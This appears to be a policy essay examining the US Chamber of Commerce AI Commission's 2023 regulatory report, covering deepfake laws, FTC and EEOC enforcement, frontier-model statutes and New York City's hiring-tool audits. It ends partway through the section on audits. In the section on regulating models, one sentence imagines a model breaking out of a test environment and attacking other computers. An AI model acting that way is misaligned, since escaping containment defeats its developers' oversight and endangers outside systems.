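# The US Chamber of Commerce AI Commission's 2023 Report: A Risk-Based Plan for Regulating AI

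## Who wrote the report and why it called for regulation

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest business lobby in the United States. In January 2022 it set up a commission to recommend how lawmakers should treat artificial intelligence (AI). The commission's report, *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation Report and Recommendations*, came out on March 9, 2023. It covers jobs, patents and defense as well as regulation. Near the front, the commissioners claim that a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy.

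Reuters (2023) called the report a departure from the Chamber's "typical anti-regulatory stance". The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be ‘top priority’ for Congress* interpreted it as a sign that large companies want a key role in crafting the rules, and found it short on specifics. The departure was probably smaller than it looked, because the Chamber had adopted its own AI principles in 2019, and its president, Suzanne Clark, was already asking for "reasonable and responsible rules" in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Launches Bipartisan Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Advance U.S. Leadership* (2022). Reuters also noted that the report's call for regulation left room for broad exceptions.

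### The Commission and its evidence

Former members of Congress John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a New Jersey Republican, chaired the Commission. Ten commissioners served with them. Five worked for companies (Salesforce, LiveRamp, Bank of America, IBM and LinkedIn), three for think tanks (the Brookings Institution, the American Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute) and two for universities (the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon). No commissioner came from a union or a civil rights group. The corporate share had risen slightly since the launch announcement, which listed nine commissioners, four of them from companies. Osonde Osoba, who was then at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had moved to LinkedIn by the time the report appeared.

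Between March and July 2022 the Commission held five field hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, and by its own count met over 87 expert witnesses. It also requested written comments on how to define AI, how to balance fairness with innovation, and how AI will affect the workforce. Richards (2022), in *AI for All*, described testimony from two of the Palo Alto witnesses. Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California argued that facial recognition should be off limits, since any tool that can find a missing person can also find a political dissident. Doug Bloch of the Teamsters union thought fears of robots taking jobs were overblown and worried more about algorithms supervising workers. The report's introduction includes Bloch's point, but the commissioners did not adopt Snow's position and advised lawmakers to avoid categorical bans except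 for conduct that is already illegal or extreme.

The cover carries a disclaimer that the report reflects the Commission only, and a footnote adds that the opinions are not those of the authors' employers. But the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the Chamber's technology policy arm, published the report, and C_TEC's president, David Hirschmann, wrote the foreword. C_TEC also answered the Commission's requests for comment, for instance in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment around fairness and ethical concerns around AI and global competitiveness* (2022), and it is among the respondents the Commission cites most. When the commissioners recommend that any regulatory approach be technology-neutral and focus on outcomes, they cite only a C_TEC submission. Before the report was out, Jordan Crenshaw of C_TEC quoted Snow and Bloch from the hearings to a House committee.

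None of this proves that the Chamber dictated the text, and the two differed on at least one subject. In its press release for the report, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) repeated an old complaint that the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles from 2022, would hamper American competitiveness. But the commissioners drew on the *Blueprint* when they advised that people should receive notice and an explanation when an automated system helps decide something about them. It seems fair to treat the report as the commissioners' own view, based on evidence to which their sponsor contributed an unusually large share.

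### The vocabulary and the five pillars

Three terms are central to the plan. Risk-based regulation sets stricter requirements for uses of AI that could do more harm, so a tool for screening mortgage applicants faces more requirements than a spam filter. A technology-neutral rule covers what a system is used for and what results, regardless of the technique behind it. For example, a ban on discriminatory hiring applies equally to a neural network and a simple scoring formula. Soft law means standards, codes of conduct and best practices that are not legally binding.

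The commissioners' favorite piece of soft law is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, released on January 26, 2023. It is voluntary. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad the consequences would be, and it organizes an institution's work on risk into four functions:

- Govern: set the policies and responsibilities under which the organization handles AI risk at all.
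- Map: work out the context in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there, including whether AI is the right tool in the first place.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks that mapping turned up.
- Manage: put money and people on those risks, and keep doing so after launch.

Onto this vocabulary the Commission built five pillars for lawmakers.

- Efficiency: check what existing law already covers, enforce it, and write new law for the gaps.
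- Neutrality: regulate applications and outcomes and leave the technology alone.
- Proportionality: where there is a gap, match the requirements to the risk.
- Collegiality: let agencies regulate AI in their own fields, but make them coordinate.
- Flexibility: encourage private-sector risk assessment and soft law, which can change faster than statutes.

Adam Thierer, one of the commissioners, interprets the plan in the R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*. In his reading, it relies mostly on agency guidelines, technical standards and consensus best practices, backed by existing rules, the courts and "potentially some targeted new policies". The commissioners expected the country to rely largely on "self-policing and self-regulation", so their warning about a failure to regulate was not a call for a big new law.

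### Why inaction would do harm

The Commission warns that failing to regulate AI will harm the economy and constrain useful technology. It is less confident about the effect on individual rights, saying only that it will "potentially" diminish them. The supporting argument is scattered over several chapters, but it can be reconstructed in three steps.

The case for regulation starts with trust. Hirschmann wrote in the foreword that Americans will not reap the benefits of AI unless they trust it. The commissioners argued that too little regulation may bring social harm, legal uncertainty and low adoption. A patient who distrusts the software will refuse it, and a bank unsure which uses are legal will put off buying it.

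The commissioners also argued that if Congress did nothing, others would write the rules. They saw this happening already, with state and local governments producing an uneven patchwork of laws and the European Union setting a global benchmark. In their view, companies would still be regulated without federal action, but under other governments' rules, which might conflict.

The last step is about rights, and the example is health care. Dave DeCaprio, co-founder of the health AI company ClosedLoop.ai, told the Austin hearing that without regulation, AI models will absorb and amplify the disparities already common in American medicine. For example, a hospital might train a model on past records to predict which patients need extra care. If one group has historically received less care than it needed, the model will predict that the group needs less. If the hospital acts on that prediction,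 the group will continue to receive less care, and the next set of records will appear to confirm the prediction.

### How good the evidence was

To support the part of its argument about trust, the Commission cited a 2021 survey in which, it wrote, a bipartisan majority wanted government oversight of algorithms. It never named the survey, and its footnote cites testimony by Evangelos Razis, a manager at the software company Workday. The description closely matches a poll of 1,500 people in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2021), where 71% wanted public or government oversight of algorithms, 69% said they would limit AI in hiring decisions, and nearly 60% distrusted it for processing loan applications and setting mortgage rates.

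If that is the survey, the commissioners reported it accurately, but whether support is "bipartisan" depends a good deal on the question. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) draws on a survey from November 2021, weeks before the Axios poll appeared. Asked about regulation of six new technologies, most Republicans and Republican-leaning independents worried more that government would go too far, while most Democrats and Democratic leaners worried more that it would not go far enough. On regulating police use of facial recognition, the public as a whole split 47% to 51%. Americans of both parties favor "oversight", but less so when a pollster mentions that government can go too far.

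A larger problem is that the commissioners gave no evidence that people and firms use AI less when oversight is missing, which their argument requires. A survey of this kind shows only that people want oversight. The commissioners' sentence saying that too little regulation may lower adoption has no footnote, while the sentence just before it, which warns that too much regulation may lower adoption, cites testimony from the World Economic Forum's Benjamin Larsen.

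The other two steps have stronger factual support. States and the European Union were writing rules. DeCaprio, who builds such models, gave a plausible account of the problem in health care, but one witness's statement cannot show how common the problem is or how much regulation would reduce it.

### The internet comparison

The Commission also wrote that, with some exceptions, light regulation had served the internet best, and that intense regulation at the start could have stymied it before its commercial value was clear. This raises the question of why AI would need rules to flourish if the internet flourished partly because it had so few.

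The two positions can both hold. If too much and too little regulation each lower adoption, as the commissioners believed, then the best amount lies somewhere in between. That amount could still be light, as it was for the internet, where fraud was illegal from the start. But this gives lawmakers no guidance until someone specifies the amount, and the internet example puts it near the low end. Arguing from there that inaction will harm the economy requires a reason to think AI is different.

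The Commission's own material suggests a decent reason to treat AI differently from the early internet. AI systems increasingly help decide who gets a job, a loan or a hospital bed, which the early commercial web mostly did not. People could leave a website that annoyed them, but someone rejected by a bad model may never learn that a model was involved. The commissioners did not draw this contrast, however, and they offered no evidence of how stricter early rules would have affected the internet.

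The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dealt with the tension in its press release by changing the finding to a warning about failure to "smartly" regulate. The added word makes the claim easier to defend but much less informative, because any bad outcome, under many rules or few, can be blamed on regulation that was not smart.

### What has happened since

AI use has grown a great deal since March 2023, even though Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. This seems to count against at least the boldest part of the report's prediction, that a failure to regulate would constrain the introduction of useful technology.

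The growth of AI adoption without a comprehensive federal law is weaker evidence against the Commission's argument than it seems. Adoption might have grown even faster with clear federal rules, or gone further in fields such as medicine and lending, where mistakes have serious consequences. The technology also improved so much in these years that its appeal could easily have outweighed any distrust. Discrimination and consumer protection law applied to AI throughout, and states kept legislating, so the period was not a clean test of leaving AI unregulated. The Commission also disliked one-size-fits-all frameworks, so a comprehensive statute was never quite what it wanted.

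Still, the trust step looks weaker than it did. Americans continue to tell pollsters they want AI regulated. In August 2023, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 56% favored a federal agency to do it, while 14% opposed one. YouGov ran the poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an AI think tank. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, reports that 75% of adults would make companies prove that AI used for decisions on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. But people can evidently want more regulation and still be optimistic about AI. In a survey described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, 43% of the people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate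 it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, 42% of voters expect AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful.

Distrust may do little to slow AI adoption, partly because the people who distrust a system are often not the ones who decide whether to use it. A job applicant does not choose the employer's screening software, and a borrower does not choose the bank's model. Their distrust affects the employer's or bank's decision only if they can go elsewhere, and often they cannot.

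The 82% figure also raises a problem for the Commission's reliance on self-regulation. If regulation is meant to earn public trust, the plan asks Americans to rely on people they say they do not trust. Soft law with outside scrutiny could perhaps overcome this, and the commissioners did want some mandatory disclosure. But the polls give no reason to think voluntary standards alone would reassure anyone.

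Rising adoption doesn't affect whether the Commission was correct about rights, though it may make the question more urgent. If DeCaprio's account of health care is correct, a biased model does more harm as more hospitals use it, whether or not patients trust it.

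## Applying existing law first and filling the gaps

Under the Commission's plan, lawmakers must define AI before they can check which existing laws cover it. The commissioners wanted a legal definition precise enough for companies to know how the law applies to them, and they relayed complaints that the best-known definitions were too broad.

### Deciding what counts as AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, had defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. Congress adopted that wording in 2020. The European Union's draft AI Act used similar language and attached a list of techniques. Almost any program fits these definitions. A spreadsheet that suggests how much stock to order, for example, makes a recommendation in pursuit of a human's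 objective. The Commission repeated the complaint that the EU draft arguably covered even a digital wristwatch, citing C_TEC in its footnotes.

The commissioners advised lawmakers to focus on systems that "learn and adapt over time", which was also C_TEC's idea. C_TEC had proposed editing the definition of AI in a 2018 defense statute. Part of that definition covered any system that works in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that can learn from experience. One of C_TEC's edits would have changed the "or" to "and", so that a system had to meet both conditions.

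That one word would exclude many programs. A program that ranks job applicants typically learns from past data before it's used and then stays fixed until its maker trains a new version, so it's unclear whether it adapts over time. If a recruiter reviews the rankings, the program arguably also has significant human oversight. It could therefore fail both parts of the test, even though the commissioners were worried about hiring software.

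The definition also fits badly with the neutrality pillar, because it depends on a technique, learning. If one landlord uses a handwritten formula and another uses a trained model, and both reject the same tenants for the same bad reason, a technology-neutral law should treat them alike. This definition covers only the landlord with the trained model. The harm is limited if the definition only triggers extra duties, since discrimination law would still apply to the formula.

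New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which the Commission describes at length, defines a tool mostly by what it does. It covers software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion. This is closer to the Commission's emphasis on uses, but the city's proposed rules left a loophole. A score combined with other criteria counted only if it outweighed each of them or overruled a human conclusion, so an employer who gave the score and the interview equal weight could avoid the law.

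The OECD and the EU later partly adopted the critics' position. The OECD's 2023 revision and the final AI Act of 2024 both define an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which helps exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. But neither requires a system to adapt after deployment, which seems right because a fixed model can discriminate as easily as one that keeps learning.

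### What older laws already cover

The Commission pointed out that society has dealt with algorithmic decisions for at least 50 years, and that using AI does not excuse anyone from existing law. It named four statutes that federal agencies had already applied to AI in their guidance.

- Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that exaggerates what its algorithm can do is deceiving customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in 2021 that selling or using racially biased algorithms could break this law.
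- The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that assemble information about people for decisions on credit, jobs, insurance or housing. A landlord who rejects someone because of a purchased tenant score must disclose that, and the applicant can dispute errors. The act generally does not cover a score that the landlord calculates from the application form alone.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, marital status and several other traits, whatever method produced the decision. Lenders must also give reasons when they turn someone down.
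- The Americans with Disabilities Act applies when hiring software screens out a person who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, explained in May 2022 that this holds even if the employer did not intend it, and even if an outside vendor designed the tool.

A strength of the Commission's approach is that none of these laws depends on a definition of AI. They apply to the landlord, lender or employer whether a clerk or a model screened the applicants. The weakness is that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third acts on the result. The commissioners listed where liability falls among the questions lawmakers still had to answer.

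### Finding a gap and filling it

After mapping existing law, lawmakers look for gaps in it. The Commission called this a "level-setting exercise" and suggested that further rules may be needed where AI does something new, affects people in a unique way or operates at a greater scale than before. The scale test is probably the most useful. A prejudiced manager harms applicants at one firm, while a flawed screening model can reject the same people at every firm that buys it. Both may violate the same statute, but enforcement that relies on individual complaints is much better suited to dealing with the manager.

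The commissioners' example was sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of a real person. Almost every state had a law against "revenge porn", the sharing of someone's intimate pictures without consent, but few of these laws covered fakes. The commissioners suggested amending them to do so. Virginia had already done this in 2019.

The case for a change became clearer a few months after the report. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes how, in October 2023, classmates of two high school students ran public photos from the victims' social media profiles through "nudify" tools. The classmates didn't need a leaked private image to do this.

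Congress responded with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on May 19, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law's two main changes were to add new crimes to the Communications Act of 1934 and to impose new duties on online platforms.

The criminal part shows why filling a gap takes more than adding the word "deepfake" to an old statute. For a real image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was obtained or created. That test makes little sense for a fake, because the person was never in the scene. For fakes, prosecutors must instead show that the person did not consent to publication. In both cases, the image must not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must either intend harm or cause it. The maximum sentence for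 both is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor.

In keeping with the Commission's neutrality pillar, Congress also avoided the argument over how to define AI. The act covers fakes made with AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means" if a reasonable person could not tell them from the real thing. Someone who forges an image with ordinary photo software is just as guilty, so no court has to decide whether the software was AI.

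The platform duties go further than the Commission's example. A covered platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, since prosecuting the person who first posted the image doesn't remove the copies. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to comply. That month, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudify tools, and the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* put the possible penalty at up to $53,088 per offense. In June, federal prosecutors seized domains that had published such images, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained the reporting process to the public.

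CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that 48 of the 50 states also have their own laws on sexual deepfakes, though the company sells face recognition software and is not an ideal source for a legal survey.

Miers accepts that the harm is serious but calls the federal act "a weapon of mass censorship". The objection has some force because a platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will delete an image before it is sure the request is valid. The criminal offense is fairly narrow, so the danger of overreach comes mainly from the removal system.

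The example broadly supports the Commission's method, but it was an easy case because hardly anyone defends sexual deepfakes of real people and lawmakers had existing statutes to use as a model. Even so, platforms did not have to comply until more than three years after the report. Closing a gap that powerful companies want to keep open would presumably take longer.

### Two conditions that summaries leave out

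The Commission set two conditions for relying on existing law: agencies need more money and technical staff, and companies must disclose some information about their AI systems. A law firm's summary on JD Supra and the article that Thierer, one of the commissioners, wrote for the R Street Institute both omit these conditions, which makes the plan seem to call for much less new action than it did.

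The evidence for the funding condition was indirect. The Commission quoted a Stanford University paper that found "a serious resource shortage, leadership vacuum, and capacity gap" in the government's execution of its own AI strategy. The paper didn't measure whether agencies had enough people to investigate a lender's model, though an agency that is slow to carry out executive orders may well be short of them. The Commission also gave no figure for how much money or how many specialists the agencies would need.

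The argument for disclosure is stronger. To prove discrimination, someone rejected by a model needs to know that a model was involved, what information went into it and how other applicants fared. The commissioners concluded that regulation was necessary to mandate "some form" of disclosure, because existing laws may be hard to enforce without the right information. They disagreed with C_TEC, which had told them that simply reporting uses of AI might solve nothing and burden companies.

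Besides notice and an explanation for the people affected, the Commission suggested that companies may have to disclose enough for agencies or independent third parties to evaluate their impact assessments, which are companies' own reviews of the harm a system could do. But the Commission noted elsewhere that companies often do not collect data on race or other protected traits, partly because privacy rules discourage it. Without that data, companies can't compare a system's effects across those groups, and a disclosure requirement alone doesn't solve that problem.

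### When enforcement shrinks

The FTC has applied existing law to AI. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after alleging that the chain's system had falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

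After the change of administration in January 2025, the FTC continued to police false advertising. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when independent testing found 53%. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, partly because it concluded that the order burdened AI innovation. These cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that section 5 still protects customers more dependably from false claims about AI than from harm done using it.

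The retreat from civil rights enforcement was sharper. In January 2025, the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website, including the disability document the Commission had cited as an example of how existing law applies to AI. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to deprioritize enforcement based on disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. By the end of September 2025, the EEOC was closing charges based solely on disparate impact.

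Losing the disparate impact doctrine is especially damaging in AI cases. A model has no motives, and its buyer may not know that it disadvantages older or Black applicants, so cases about biased software tend to depend on showing unequal results. Without the doctrine, an agency has to look for proof of intent, which often won't exist.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the law still protects people who are able to sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that Workday's screening software discriminated by age, among other traits. In May 2025 a federal court in California let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. The court had earlier accepted that a software vendor might be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product, which partly answers the Commission's question about liability.

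Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for agency enforcement, since they're slow and expensive and depend on a plaintiff who suspects that software was responsible. When public enforcement shrinks, mandatory disclosure becomes more important, because applicants and their lawyers have to find violations that investigators no longer look for. The commissioners expected enforcement of existing law to give companies regulatory certainty. Companies that buy hiring software still face the same employment statutes as in 2023, and courts still apply them, but a federal agency is now much less interested in enforcing part of them.

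### Regulating uses or regulating models

Minnesota departed from the neutrality pillar by passing a law against nudification technology itself, and by late July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudify apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. His complaint illustrates the advantage of targeting conduct, as the federal crime does by covering someone who publishes a fake. A ban on a capability may also cover image software with many lawful uses.

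That reasoning works less well when the danger arises while a company is still building or testing a model, rather than when someone uses it. Suppose a developer trains a model that can help design a biological weapon. Thieves might steal it before release, or it might break out of a test environment and attack other computers. Most use-based rules would not apply, because the model has no customers yet and isn't being used to evaluate loan or job applications. Existing law could punish some of the damage afterward, but it would do little to make the developer look for the danger beforehand.

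The Commission put most of the responsibility on the deployer, the organization that uses a system. It reasoned that developers may offer general tools with low-risk purposes, and that the customer controls how those tools are then used. This is sensible for a tool that sorts invoices, but it does not cover a model that is dangerous before it has any customers.

Lawmakers have since written rules for models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025,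 is similar and takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models since August 2025. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and their providers must also test them and work to reduce that risk.

Thierer's article for the R Street Institute makes the main argument against rules like these, which is that digital products now change over weeks and months, too fast for static, top-down regulation to keep up. This argument clearly applies to computing thresholds. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold next year may be more capable than one above it today, and the tenfold difference between California's threshold and the EU's suggests that nobody knows where to set it. Thresholds also don't depend on how a model is used, so a developer whose model mostly drafts emails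 has the same duties as one whose model mostly probes computer networks.

These objections are better arguments for careful drafting than for having no rules about models. The EU can revise its threshold without passing a new statute, and California's SB 53 requires yearly recommendations for updating its definitions. The burden falls on a small number of large developers, not on the businesses that use their models to draft emails. SB 53 also lets companies write their own safety plans, so it prescribes few techniques that could go out of date. However, this flexibility also lets a company comply by setting itself an easy standard.

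The Commission's own tests for gaps in existing law seem to support some rules about the technology itself, since a model that is dangerous before anyone deploys it is doing something new. The commissioners also allowed that the government might identify areas of AI innovation to keep under its own control, as it does with nuclear technology. They mentioned this as an exception to their advice against bans and never reconciled it with the neutrality pillar, although the government would probably need such a rule to control that work.

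## Sorting AI uses by risk and setting requirements

Once lawmakers have found a gap in existing law, they have to match the new rule to the risk. The Commission spread its procedure for this over several chapters, but a lawmaker could follow it in this order:

1. Check whether the use falls in a sensitive area: legal rights, safety, freedom, or access to housing, education, employment or health care.
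2. If it does, require the company to carry out an impact assessment.
3. Classify the use as low-medium, high or unacceptable risk, according to its effect on individuals and communities.
4. For high-risk uses, require legal safeguards and disclosure before launch.
5. For low-medium-risk uses, rely on soft law such as the NIST AI RMF.
6. Ban a use only if the conduct is already illegal or extreme.

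The sensitive areas determine who has to do an assessment, and the assessment determines the risk tier, so no use is high-risk merely because of its sector. For example, the Commission reported a suggestion from health care that AI directly affecting patient care count as higher risk and AI used early in drug research as lower risk, because any resulting product still has to go through clinical trials.

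This arrangement avoids a circular problem in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the Commission described as a similar approach. Under that law, a company must assess its processing of personal data when the processing is likely to be high-risk, so it has to guess the risk before assessing it. A list of areas is simpler to apply because an employer, for example, knows that its software is for hiring without estimating the risk.

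The requirements for the lowest-risk uses are less clear. The commissioners wrote that "as-necessary required" regulations would apply to uses with negligible risk, and that stricter ones would apply "in contrast" as risks increase. Read literally, this means even a spam filter would face some required rules. But their example for lesser-risk uses is nonbinding best practices and soft-law assessments. They probably meant that harmless uses would face no new binding rules unless a gap turned up, but a bill would need clearer wording.

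### An interview scheduler and a screening tool

Suppose an employer buys two AI tools. One schedules interviews for applicants a recruiter has already chosen. The other reads applications and rejects some before anyone at the company sees them.

Both tools affect access to employment, so both need an impact assessment. The scheduler's can be short because the worst likely outcome is an inconvenient time. That puts the tool in the low-medium tier, where the employer can follow the NIST framework voluntarily. But the employer should check what happens when an applicant doesn't reply. If the scheduler drops anyone who fails to pick a slot within a day, it is rejecting applicants too and belongs in a higher tier. A law that listed scheduling software as harmless would miss these rejections, which is a good reason to classify tools by their effects.

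The screening tool decides who gets considered for a job, so it is high-risk. The Commission left most of the required safeguards for lawmakers to specify, but an obvious one is to compare how often the tool advances different groups. Suppose that in a trial 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 56 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

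0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

Women advanced at 70% of the men's rate. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 80%, the tool would have had to advance 64 women, eight more than it did.

A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove discrimination. The men may have had more of the experience the job requires, or the gap may be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. If the tool had advanced 10 of 25 men and 7 of 25 women, the ratio would also be 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

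A good ratio can also mislead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that combining data from several positions or employers can obscure the differences between them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each apply for office jobs. If the tool advances 40% of the men and 20% of the women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs, the combined rate is 30% for both sexes. The combined ratio is then 1.0, even though the ratio for each type of job is 0.5.

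The employer then has to fix the tool. The Commission recommended that companies emulate a 2021 framework from BSA, a software trade group, which suggests correcting a biased system by changing its output. In hiring, that could be illegal, because federal law prohibits employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. Changing what the tool measures and testing it again would be safer.

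The vendor and the employer would share these duties. The vendor knows what data it trained the model on, while the employer chooses the cutoff and sees who gets hired. The commissioners wanted legislation to spell out each one's responsibilities and pointed to NIST's companion *Playbook* for help, but they left it to lawmakers to decide how to divide them.

Applicants would get the notice and explanation the Commission wanted for automated decisions, and could request an accommodation or the data collected about them. The commissioners put "redress" and "remediation" in the heading of this recommendation, but wrote nothing under it about how a rejected applicant could get a wrong decision reversed.

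### Bans, safe harbors and sandboxes

The commissioners took their examples of extreme uses from the prohibitions in the EU's draft AI Act, which covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of children or people with mental disabilities, social scoring, and remote biometric identification by police. Including the last one brings the commissioners a little closer to the view of Jacob Snow, the witness who wanted facial recognition off limits, although they listed it only in a footnote.

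The commission's main argument against wider bans was that AI crosses borders, so a country that bans a use cedes control to countries that don't. This argument has some force for research, which can move abroad, but much less for uses like tenant screening, where an American ban would protect American tenants whatever landlords do elsewhere.

The Commission also worried that strict requirements would discourage companies from building high-risk systems, including some that matter for national security. As one remedy, it suggested rewarding thorough assessments with safe harbors, which normally give legal protection to companies that take specified precautions. It did not say what liability these safe harbors would remove.

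The other remedy was the regulatory sandbox, usually a supervised trial in which a company tests a product while a regulator watches, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. The commissioners strongly supported sandboxes but used the word for three things. They first defined sandboxes as regional hubs for training and digital equity, then gave the example of a health insurer's collection of de-identified records for testing algorithms, and only then described the supervised trial. Regional hubs may be worthwhile, but a regulator would need something like the supervised trial to learn which requirements work. The employer in the example might run its screening tool alongside human recruiters for several months and share the results with the regulator before letting the tool reject anyone.

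### New York City's experiment with audits

The Commission would have the company assess its own screening tool, but New York City requires an independent auditor. Under Local Law 144, the city's 2021 law on hiring tools, the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and race no more than a year before the tool is used. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the law covers tools that help with hiring or promotion decisions, so the screening tool would probably need an audit and the scheduler would not. The law sets no passing score, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 can publish it and keep using the tool, as long as doing so doesn't violate discrimination law.

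Enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

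These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt, which the paper calls "null compliance".

The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, some auditors gave a possible explanation: many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The study, *Auditing Work* (2024), drew on 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

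Those clients may have been sensible not to publish. A bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the city's penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. No federal safe harbor protects employers that publish. New York's experience therefore supports the Commission's interest in safe harbors, but a broad one would be a mistake, because applicants who couldn't use audit results in court would lose some of their best evidence. It would be better to reduce penalties for employers that publish a bad result and promptly fix the tool.

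For a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

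Missing data made even the good results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but 28% could fall below 0.8 even if these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. Some audits didn't use real applicants at all. In at least one, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats people.

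The city's formula has another weakness when a tool scores applicants. The auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, and *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this cannot reliably detect bias, because groups can differ elsewhere in the range. For example, half the men and half the women might score above the median, while almost everyone in the top tenth is a man. The audit would show no difference between men and women, even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth and so saw very few women.

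City enforcement did little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective". State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

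### Whether the case against mandatory audits still holds

The Commission gave three reasons for not requiring third-party audits. Experts had not agreed on technical standards for auditing AI, no professional body trained or governed the auditors, and companies could shop for an auditor with favorable methods. But in March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, called for audits of high-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

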